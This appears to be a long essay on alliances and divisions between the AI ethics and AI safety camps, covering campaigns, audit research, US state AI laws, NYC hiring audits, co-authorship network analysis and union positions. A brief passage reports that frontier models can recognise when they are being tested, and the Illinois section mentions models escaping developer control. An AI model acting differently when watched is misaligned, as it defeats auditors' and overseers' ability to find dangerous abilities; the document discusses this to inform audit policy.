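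Gebru's objection stems from the beliefs behind the safety camp. With the philosopher Émile Torres, she coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of ideologies including effective altruism and longtermism. A profile in Time reports their argument that these ideologies are linked to eugenics and have inspired some of the people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. If they are right, many people who fear AGI share a philosophy with the people building it, so working with the safety camp would strengthen the ideas that started the race to build AGI. Gebru also criticised Sanders for adopting "doomer" views, according to Blockchain.News' *Timnit Gebru Critiques TESCREAL Narratives* (2026), a second-hand summary of her social media posts.

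People can accept much of this critique and still join these campaigns. Globaïa, an environmental group that signed the declaration, also publishes *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which explains Gebru and Torres's argument to a general audience. Frieda Lurken of Pull the Plug told Transformer that both sides had good points. She thought campaigners could discuss both the harm AI does now and less likely but very serious dangers, without presenting them as competing concerns.

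Lurken's answer is enough for a march, where every speaker can have a turn, but it is less persuasive for a bill, because legislators have limited time and may pass only one of a coalition's demands. Ethics researchers who stay away cannot insist that a joint text mention the police, but if they join and lose that argument, their names will appear under a demand about superintelligence that they consider hype. Whether they should take that risk depends partly on how much the other allies need them, and the declaration attracted hundreds of signatories without them.

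### Émile Torres and Stop AI

Torres is an exception. Torres helped develop the critique of the safety camp's ideology and has called effective altruism "sort of a cult", but publicly supported Stop AI, which demands a permanent ban on AGI and the shutdown of OpenAI. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, published in November 2025, reports that Torres appeared on the first episode of the group's podcast, posted a photograph in a "Stop AI" T-shirt and for a time displayed a stop sign emoji that its supporters use.

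That is evidence of public support and one joint appearance, but it does not establish that Torres helped plan protests, write demands or run the organisation. The evidence comes from a journalist, not from Torres or the group. Transformer discloses that the Future of Life Institute funds its publisher, which is relevant to its coverage of PauseAI's rivals.

Stop AI shared Torres's demand for a ban and was as hostile as Torres to the rest of the safety camp. One of its protesters climbed onto the stage at an effective altruism conference to insult a speaker who chaired Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and another shouted during an event with Bengio. Torres could therefore ally with the group and still oppose effective altruism.

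Joint campaigning also had risks. In November 2025 Stop AI said that one of its senior members had renounced non-violence and assaulted a colleague, and that he might attack OpenAI's staff. The group reported him to the authorities, and Torres denounced his alleged actions. PauseAI US said that it had never worked with Stop AI, although both groups demand an immediate halt. According to PauseAI, Stop AI's founders set up their own group because PauseAI would not let them break the law in protests.

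Avoiding Stop AI did not keep PauseAI clear of the problem. After an attack on Sam Altman in April 2026, Fortune reported that the suspect had been linked to comments on PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that such violence might have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm about extinction before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action.

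## Joint work on audits, disclosure and state regulation

Reformists in the two camps can cooperate without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. One auditor may want to know whether a hiring program rejects too many women, and another whether a chatbot could help someone build a weapon. Both need access to the system and protection from legal action by the company that made it. Since 2022, researchers from both camps have developed these demands in papers that build on one another. Some American states have written parts of them into law. New York City has also passed an audit law, which failed because it was badly designed.

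### What outside auditors need

Deborah Raji, who had helped to re-test Amazon's facial recognition, later worked with three Stanford researchers on *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which compares audits of company accounts, pollution, nursing homes and children's toys to find lessons for AI auditors. They argue that an audit may be no better than self-inspection if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the questions and faces few consequences. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors were more accurate when a common fund paid them than when the inspected firms did. Car owners who can choose where to have their emissions tested likewise favour lenient garages.

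They therefore proposed an oversight board to set standards and monitor auditors, possibly with the power to discipline them. A regulator or central fund would choose or pay the auditors, and a register would hold summaries of their findings. A national system for reporting incidents would help auditors decide where to look first. Such systems are known to be biased. People in poor neighbourhoods, for example, report fewer problems to their city, so the national system's operators would have to seek out reports from people who seldom complain.

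Raji and colleagues considered lack of access the biggest weakness in AI auditing. Researchers in the safety camp took up that problem in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). They came from universities, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Apollo Research, which tests frontier models, and included Max Tegmark and David Krueger, who campaign against superintelligence. The team presented the paper at the ethics camp's main conference and drew on Raji's earlier work on the limits of audits.

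An auditor with black-box access can only send a system inputs and look at its outputs. White-box access also lets her examine the model's internal workings and train it further. Outside-the-box access, as Casper and colleagues call it, covers the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results. They argue that outputs alone can mislead, because nobody can try every input and a developer who knows the test can correct the tested answers without fixing the underlying fault. A program might pass a simple statistical test for discrimination although its reasoning is biased. A model that refuses dangerous requests may still have the dangerous ability, which further training can bring out. The ethics camp cares most about the first problem and the safety camp about the second, but an auditor needs deeper access to investigate either.

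Companies object that such access could leak their secrets. In response, the paper proposes letting auditors run their analyses in a secure room or through a controlled interface that does not let them copy the model. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum for any audit and ask when auditors need more. They point out that black-box access at least yields evidence about the actual system, which a company's documents may not.

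Researchers who test a model without an invitation also risk losing their accounts or being sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that leading companies' terms of service prohibited much independent testing and that companies had suspended researchers without warning. Its 23 authors, experts in security, privacy, law and AI safety, wanted people to investigate harms ranging from hate speech and fake intimate images to weapons of mass destruction. They asked companies for two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing their findings, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts. Since someone planning a crime could also claim to be a researcher, companies could let universities or non-profits decide who qualifies.

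Longpre and a larger group extended this work in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports about many kinds of harm, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone it concerns. A flaw may concern several developers, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. The co-authors included Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's work on algorithmic ethics, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

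Raji, Casper and Longpre were all in the writing group of Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), to which 96 experts contributed. The report covers bias, privacy and environmental damage as well as loss of control. It summarises evidence and recommends no policies, so its contributors did not have to agree on what governments should do.

The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), also had contributors from both camps. Its senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. However, the report concentrated on risks at the frontier of AI. It left bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, subjects that matter to the ethics camp, to other assessments, such as one by a United Nations panel. The Pro-Human AI Declaration had a similar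 gap.

### Encode's two campaigns

Encode, the youth organisation that joined the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter on licensing, began in the ethics camp. Sneha Revanur founded it as a teenager in 2020 to oppose Proposition 25, a Californian ballot measure on whether a 2018 law, SB 10, should take effect. The law would have ended cash bail and required every county to use risk assessment tools when deciding whom to release before trial.

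Encode signed the coalition statement in Human Rights Watch's *Coalition Opposes California Proposition 25* (2020), along with the racial justice group Color of Change and the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition. The signatories also opposed cash bail, but they thought SB 10 would be worse. They rejected any use of SB 10's risk assessment tools, which is an abolitionist position. They called the tools inherently biased and warned that judges could adjust the scoring to jail more people. The law would also have let judges hold people without bail in nearly all felony cases, and given probation departments large sums to assess and monitor defendants. The coalition wanted only people accused of the most serious crimes to be jailed before trial, and only after a full hearing showed they were a threat.

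Fifty-six per cent of voters rejected the measure, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020). The result kept risk assessment tools from becoming compulsory but left cash bail in place. SPUR, a Californian policy organisation, noted that some reform groups had ended up on the same side as the bail bond industry. Ben Green's argument against replacing bail with an algorithm may still be right, but people who reject a flawed reform cannot count on getting a better one soon.

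Four years later, Encode, the Center for AI Safety's political arm and Economic Security California Action co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, hire outside auditors each year and protect whistleblowers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Alex Hanna later cited the bill in making the distraction argument.

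Encode had thus moved from an abolitionist demand in the ethics camp to a reformist one in the safety camp. The two are compatible, since someone can think both that courts should never use an algorithm to decide who stays in jail and that companies may build large models if they test them. But Encode made these demands four years apart, and many of its 2020 allies worked on prisons and policing, not on AI. Its history shows that one organisation could move between the camps and from abolition to reform, but not that the rest of its first coalition followed.

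### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The ban threatened the goals of abolitionists and reformers in both camps. It could have covered city restrictions on facial recognition and New York's law on hiring software, as well as any state's attempt to regulate or halt frontier models.

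People from each position opposed it. EPIC, a privacy group that campaigns for a ban on face surveillance, objected, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute testified against the proposal in Congress. In the safety camp, PauseAI's American branch and Encode campaigned against it. Dario Amodei called a ten-year moratorium too blunt in *The New York Times*, though he wanted a federal transparency standard. Opponents outside both camps included 40 state attorneys general and many Republican governors.

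On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The margin exaggerates the senators' agreement, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading Senate supporter, voted to remove it after a compromise had collapsed. It is also impossible to separate the camps' influence from that of the governors. Still, the episode is the clearest case in which a shared opponent united people from all four positions. They could act together because they only had to agree that states should remain free to legislate, even if they wanted different laws afterwards.

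Republican leaders tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill later that year and failed. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. States kept legislating, and New York passed a law on frontier AI that same month, as California had in September. By the summer of 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring considered a federal law unlikely in the near term and judged that California, New York and Illinois had in effect set a national standard (*Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

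### Illinois requires audits of frontier developers

Illinois went further than the other two states with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits become compulsory in January 2028.

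Each developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone cause mass casualties, carrying out an attack on its own or escaping its developer's control. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its plan. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

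OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez praised it for combining transparency with "independent verification", according to StateScoop. Springfield Business Journal reported that TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. OpenAI and Anthropic, which auditors will inspect, may support the bill because they expect a useful check, because they expect an easy one, or because they want smaller rivals to face the same rules as those rivals grow. The Act offers the ethics camp little directly, since discrimination is not among the catastrophic risks it covers.

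California's 2025 law requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but not to hire auditors. Two bills introduced there that year were meant to develop the auditing profession. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors with rules of conduct. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and its original version gave certified developers some protection from lawsuits. That protection would make auditors' independence even more important, because a lenient certificate could cause an injured person to lose a lawsuit.

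### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144 has required bias audits of hiring software in New York City since July 2023. An employer that uses a program to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The main result is the impact ratio. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8, because their rate is 0.8 times the men's. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city sets no minimum. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 can satisfy the audit law by publishing it, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

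For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search 391 employers' websites as job seekers would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Two employers could use the same program, and only the one that gave its score more weight would need an audit. Outsiders cannot tell these cases from violations, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

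Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. The city can fine them up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but a published audit might help applicants bring a discrimination case that would cost the employer much more. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, which could mean that the software was fair or that employers with worse results did not publish them.

Researchers led by the American Civil Liberties Union later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024 (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). They found 116, covering about 2 per cent of America's 500 largest companies. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register, and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

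Many audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex, which can hide a disparity. Suppose a program advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. If another 40 applicants did not state their sex but were all women, and the program advanced 10 of them, the true rate for women is 52 out of 140 and the ratio falls to 0.74. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often determine whether an audit met the 0.8 guideline. Yet early news coverage had described the law as making companies prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist". This is a mild form of the legitimation argument, since the public could take a published audit as proof that the software is fair.

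In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to his newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the responsible agency struggled to spot violations when employers had not disclosed that they used AI. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's article, reports that city staff reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, where the state's auditors found at least 17. It also reports that the agency relied on complaints and had received two, and that when the auditors made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, staff directed only three to the right place.

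DCI Consulting, a firm that sells these audits, reports in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees. Better enforcement would help, but inspectors would still depend on employers' own judgement about whether the law applies to them.

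### Whether frontier audits would do better

| | New York City | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| **Who needs an audit** | Employers whose hiring software meets a definition that they interpret themselves | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| **What the auditor checks** | Selection rates by race and sex, with no pass mark | Whether the company follows its own safety plan |
| **Who hires the auditor** | The employer | The developer |
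| **Who enforces the law** | A city agency, mostly after complaints | The state attorney general |
| **Penalty** | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

Illinois's law avoids the worst of New York's problems. Only a few companies build frontier models and earn that much, and the attorney general can identify them, so a missing audit will be much easier to recognise as a violation. The law also applies to the companies that make the models, whereas New York's applies to employers, most of whom rent their software from a vendor, and Groves and colleagues (2024) found in *Auditing Work* that auditors had trouble getting the data they needed.

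Two other weaknesses remain. The developer still hires its auditor, which Raji and colleagues warned against in 2022 when they criticised New York's bill for lacking rules on how to choose or vet auditors. The developer also writes the promises it is audited against, as well as its own capability thresholds, so a company with a vague plan could pass more easily than one with a strict plan. The fines may not change this much, since $3 million is 0.6 per cent of the revenue at which the audit duty begins.

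Frontier models are also harder to audit than simpler hiring software because they can recognise when someone is testing them. Bengio and colleagues report that this now happens more often, so a dangerous ability could escape notice until after release. Their finding casts doubt on Cen and Alur's 2024 claim that black-box results were "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. An auditor who only compares a company's paperwork with its plan would not discover such an ability, and one who only questions the model might not either. The deeper access that Casper and colleagues recommend would give her a better chance, because she could examine the model's internal workings and train it further to look for abilities it had not shown.

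## Testing which division is stronger

The alliances described so far are the ones that journalists and researchers chose to write about, and unusual alliances attract more attention than routine ones. A march that joins people who fear extinction with illustrators losing work gets more coverage than a paper by two auditors from the same camp. To find out whether shared demands or shared camps do more to bring people together, someone would have to count the routine alliances too.

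### Counting ties

A tie here means two people or organisations did something together, such as signing a text, running a campaign or writing a paper. An observer assigns each to a camp according to the harms they mainly work on, and records whether they wanted the technology in question stopped or regulated. Because positions can change, the observer should use those held when the two acted together. Encode, for example, opposed an algorithm outright in 2020 and sought rules for frontier models in 2024.

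In a hypothetical example, the observer finds 100 ties. Of these, 30 join people who share both a camp and a demand. Another 25 join people from different camps who make the same demand, and 35 join people in the same camp who disagree about whether to stop or regulate. The last 10 join people who differ in both camp and demand.

Network researchers often summarise such counts with the E-I index, which Krackhardt and Stern introduced in 1988. If *E* is the number of external ties, which cross a line, and *I* is the number of internal ties, which do not, the index is

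(*E* − *I*) / (*E* + *I*).

The index runs from −1, when every tie stays inside a group, to +1, when every tie crosses between groups, as Hanneman and Riddle explain in *Introduction to social network methods*. In the example, 35 ties cross the camp line and 65 do not, so the index for camp is −0.30. For demand, 45 ties cross and 55 do not, which gives −0.10. The camp division is stronger because more ties stay between people in the same camp than between people with the same demand.

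Ties that cross neither line or both lines affect the two results equally, so the ranking depends only on the other two numbers, 25 and 35. These correspond to an ethics researcher's choice between an ally who shares her demand and one who shares her camp.

### Group sizes and chance

This ranking can be wrong if one group is much larger than another. Everett and Borgatti (2012), in *Categorical attribute based centrality*, illustrate the problem with an invented network that has 50 possible pairs within groups and 25 between them. Ten of the pairs within groups and five of the pairs between them have ties. That is a fifth of each kind, so people are choosing partners without regard to group, but the index is −0.33, which looks like a clear preference for one's own group.

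The same thing could happen with the 100 invented ties. Suppose they connect 100 people, with at most one tie between any two, and half of each camp wants to stop AI while the other half wants to regulate it. The table compares two camps of 50 with camps of 80 and 20.

| What the tie crosses | Ties | Possible pairs, camps of 50 and 50 | Share with a tie | Possible pairs, camps of 80 and 20 | Share with a tie |
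|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither line** | 30 | 1,200 | 2.5% | 1,650 | 1.8% |
| **Camp only** | 25 | 1,250 | 2.0% | 800 | 3.1% |
| **Demand only** | 35 | 1,250 | 2.8% | 1,700 | 2.1% |
| **Both lines** | 10 | 1,250 | 0.8% | 800 | 1.3% |

If the camps are equal in size, people are more likely to work with someone from their own camp who disagrees about the demand than with someone from the other camp. The same ties give the opposite result when one camp is larger. Its members have many colleagues who disagree with them but few people in the other camp to work with, so 25 ties between the camps are more than chance would produce.

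An observer therefore needs a random baseline. Hanneman and Riddle describe a test in which a computer keeps the groups and the number of ties fixed, redistributes the ties at random thousands of times, and compares the real index with the results. *The E-I index uncovered* (2025), a conference paper, warns that researchers often misinterpret such tests and gives a formula for what chance alone would produce. The test can show that camp and demand each matter more than chance would predict, but not which matters more. To learn that, the observer has to compare the rates directly.

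The word "demand" also needs careful definition, because abolitionists in the two camps usually want to stop different things. A campaigner against facial recognition and a campaigner against superintelligence share an attitude to reform, but neither can support the other's bill without taking on a new cause. Auditors in both camps, by contrast, need the same access to the same models. If reformists form more ties across the camps, this may be because they have more shared work, so a fair count would record whether the partners had a common target.

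### Who writes papers with whom

The closest thing to a real count is a study of academic papers by Roytburg and Miller (2025), *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model, in that order, to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classed papers that matched only safety terms, such as "reward hacking", as safety, and papers that matched only ethics terms, such as "predictive policing", as ethics. About a tenth matched both. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors who had more than one paper.

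Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations joined two authors from the same camp. This gives an E-I index of −0.66, a much deeper division than in the invented example. If the camps are about the same size, random pairing would put only about half of the collaborations within a camp. The result also differed noticeably from those of the randomised networks they used for comparison.

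They also measured how many steps separate two authors. Co-authors are one step apart, people who share a co-author are two steps apart, and so on. They found that 16.9 per cent of cross-camp pairs were connected within five steps, whereas 21.5 per cent would have been if the labels "safety" and "ethics" had been assigned at random.

Part of this gap exists because ethics researchers are loosely connected to one another. Within five steps, 15.0 per cent of ethics pairs were linked, compared with 23.6 per cent of safety pairs. An ethics author was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a randomly chosen safety author than of another ethics author. Within seven steps, cross-camp pairs were connected almost as often as pairs within a camp, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

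A bigger problem is that 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors counted as mixed, because their papers matched terms from both lists. Only 27 per cent were purely safety and 22 per cent purely ethics. By these definitions, a purely safety author and a purely ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because a shared paper would make at least one of them mixed. Yet the published rates cover only two camps and imply that about 17 per cent of collaborations were between them. The calculation must therefore have placed some mixed authors in one of the two camps. Roytburg and Miller do not state the rule for doing so, and another rule might give a noticeably different figure.

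The keywords also define the camps more broadly than the political dispute does. The safety list includes "explainability" and "robustness", so a researcher who studies how a bank's software explains its refusals could be counted in the safety camp even if her concern is discrimination. So could someone who makes chatbots harder to trick but has no opinion about extinction.

Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the camps depends on a few brokers, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains between safety and ethics authors. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the camp labels at random, and 38.3 per cent when they rewired the network at random while keeping each author's number of connections. Chance therefore produces much of the concentration, because a few prolific authors connect many people whether or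 not the camps are divided.

The study is good evidence that researchers tend to write with people who work on similar subjects. It is much weaker evidence of political alliances, since co-authors may share a laboratory or a method and disagree about what governments should do. It does not measure the demand line, because a paper on error rates, for example, seldom states whether police should have the software. Researchers could extend the study by matching the people in its data to the open letters and coalition statements they have signed, though this would leave out the many who sign nothing.

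### Weighing political ties by their cost

Political ties are harder to count because they vary so much in size. The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence has more than 50,000 signatures, which makes about 1.25 billion pairs of people who signed the same text. Three organisations that spend a year writing a bill together make three pairs. Pairs from the petition would make up almost all of a simple count, so an observer should count each kind of tie separately and give more weight to those that require effort or sacrifice from the partners.

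Signing a statement usually carries little risk. The risk is greater when it exposes the signatory to criticism from her own side, as it would if a well-known critic of "AI hype" signed a warning about superintelligence. Later behaviour can also show how little a signature committed someone to. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, signed the 2025 call for a prohibition. In September 2026 he and Bernie Sanders both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), Sanders called for an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence, but Bannon argued for a slower pace and a national regulator.

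Shared money and staff are better evidence, because an organisation that gives them to an ally has less for its own work. People from both camps spent time on the auditing research, and the sponsors of SB 1047 divided the work of promoting it. On the abolitionist side, the best-documented funding goes from the Future of Life Institute to PauseAI, both in the safety camp. Election spending mostly reflects other divisions. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* reports that the investor Marc Andreessen and his allies fund candidates of both parties who promote AI, and that Anthropic is leading an effort to match them.

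A concession on priorities is even stronger evidence. At the Washington conference, Sanders wanted a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI. Both could speak there despite this disagreement, but a bill that dealt with China would require one of them to give way. Until one of them does, their alliance shows only that they have a common opponent.

The clearest test would be an offer that gave one camp what it wanted at the expense of its allies in the other. For example, Congress could propose a bill that prohibited superintelligence but also stopped cities from banning facial recognition. Safety campaigners who rejected the bill would be putting loyalty to fellow abolitionists above their own main goal, while accepting it would show that they kept to the alliance only while it required no sacrifice. Reformists would face a similar test if a state offered to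 require yearly audits of frontier developers in exchange for repealing audit requirements for hiring software.

Whether partners work together again also matters, since those who feel cheated seldom come back. Researchers from both camps have worked together on papers and reports about auditing for several years. Campaigns to stop AI have also repeated their demands with overlapping supporters, but most began in 2025 or later, so there has been less time to see which partners return.

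### Other explanations

Even a careful count of alliances could mislead if another factor explains both the division between ethics and safety and the division between abolition and reform. People might ally with those who share their distrust of technology companies, their belief about how powerful AI will become, their political party or their economic interests. These factors overlap with both divisions, so the useful cases are those in which the explanations predict different allies.

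**Trust in industry.** Many people who want to stop AI distrust AI companies, and so do many reformists who demand independent auditors. Supporters of rapid development can be suspicious too. The Standard reports that they accuse people worried about AI of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. Connor Leahy and Emily Bender both distrust the companies but disagree about whether AI could kill everyone. Distrust alone therefore does not determine whether someone wants AI stopped or regulated, or whom they will accept as an ally.

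Explaining alliances by belief about AI's power comes close to restating what defines the camps, which already differ over whether people could lose control of AI. Sharing the ethics camp's doubts about extinction also doesn't make someone its ally. Andreessen has called fears of existential risk overblown, Texas Public Radio notes, but he opposes the regulation that DAIR and the AI Now Institute want. Disagreeing about the risk can prevent an alliance, as it did for Nathalie Maréchal, but people with very different estimates of the risk still wrote the first *International AI Safety Report* together.

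Two press guides from September 2026 give different impressions of which division matters most because they sort people differently. Texas Public Radio makes the camps seem most important by sorting people largely by what they believe about AI. It has separate groups for "safetyists", effective altruists, AI ethics and people who regard AI as a normal technology, and it does not divide any of these by whether their members want to stop AI or regulate it. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* gives more prominence to demands. It sorts executives into those who want to slow down, those who want to speed up and those in between, and politicians by whether they want regulation.

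The guides also went out of date quickly. Texas Public Radio listed OpenAI's Greg Brockman with the "tech right", which wants AI development free of regulation, but by the end of November he was proposing limits for the whole industry. The New York Times itself classed Sam Altman and Elon Musk as having shifted.

Party clearly has some influence on politicians' positions on AI regulation. The New York Times lists five politicians who support regulation: two Democrats, two Republicans and Sanders, an independent. The two it lists as opponents, Trump and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, are both Republicans. But party doesn't explain why the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin are sponsoring a bill together to make AI companies liable for harm. The sample is also tiny, and the categories are so broad that John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, is listed as a supporter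 of regulation although he favours a "light touch". Party seems to explain what a coalition leaves out, such as limits on the police, better than it explains who joins.

**Economic interest.** American unions offer the best test, because they belong to one movement but have different stakes in AI. Mills Rodrigo (2025), in *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI*, found that in October 2025 they still broadly agreed that AI needs rules and that workers should have a say in how employers use it. Several lobbied against the proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws. Some also raised concerns common in the ethics camp, such as discriminatory hiring software.

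The proposed moratorium on data centres then divided the unions. Arria's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (2026) reports that unions of nurses, professors and flight attendants supported the bill. Hsu's *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (2026) reports that the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers asked its 900,000 members to lobby against any moratorium. Its members build data centres and expect to upgrade the equipment for years. AP's *In the PR battle for AI data centers* (2026) illustrates how much work is at stake for building unions. An official in central Ohio estimated that data centres account for at least 40 per cent of the hours worked by their members there. A boilermakers' branch in Pennsylvania that had recruited no apprentices for four years was assembling a class of more than 200.

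The building unions' position is reformist in form. Rob Bair, who leads Pennsylvania's building trades council, told AP that communities should ask companies for better plans or money for schools instead of giving "a blunt 'no'". By the end of October 2026, *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) had summarised the conflict as one between the construction work AI brings and the other jobs it might replace.

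The two sides' interests explain this split better than their camps do, since neither side consists of AI researchers and both want rules on how employers use AI. Interests explain opposition to the moratorium better than support for it. Professors and flight attendants do not lose income when someone builds a data centre, although they may fear what companies will do with the computing power. The nurses' union has a more direct grievance. It has campaigned against hospital software that calculates how much care patients need. Hsu says some hospitals agreed to negotiate over the software but did not give it up.

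The same reasoning can be applied, with caution, to the two camps. Employees of AI companies have a financial reason to prefer conditions to a halt, and auditors have a financial reason to prefer compulsory audits to a ban. But Karnofsky said he would prefer a pause despite his family's stake in the companies, and Joy Buolamwini, whose audits made her well known, asked Congress to halt police use of facial recognition. To measure how financial interest affects people's demands, a researcher would need to follow people who change jobs and see whether their demands change too.

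### Whether talk of catastrophe displaces present harms

The distraction argument gives the ethics camp a practical reason to avoid working with the safety camp even when both want the same law, because a joint campaign might damage the ethics camp's own cause. Experiments have tested part of this argument.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in the United Kingdom. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of one newspaper so that tone would not affect the answers. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes,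 how likely those outcomes were or how much impact they would have.

Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, the same headlines also slightly raised the rating for immediate harms, contrary to the distraction argument. The second experiment gave the argument some support. People who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple hypotheses. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce this drop. In all conditions of that experiment, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

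Hoes and Gilardi therefore have good evidence that a few headlines do not make the public forget about bias or job losses. However, participants could rate one concern higher without rating another lower, whereas a legislator with time for one hearing has to choose. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, the experiments count against distraction in individuals but do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

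In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) question one version of the distraction argument, which holds that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and that these distract from present harms. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about existential risk. Even if the talk did bring in money, someone would still have to show that the money drew attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues accept that technology executives who oppose regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from those harms. A study of institutions could compare grants, hearings and staff for work on discrimination before and after existential risk became prominent, but it would have to separate the effect of that prominence from the effect of ChatGPT's release a few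 months earlier.

Safety campaigners have their own reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation and that concern rises when people hear about nearer threats. Some of the researchers work for advocacy groups and so have an interest in what persuades the public, but their advice fits the way recent marches and declarations have combined extinction with everyday worries. The nearer threats they emphasise are lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, so a safety campaigner could follow their advice without ever mentioning facial recognition or predictive policing.
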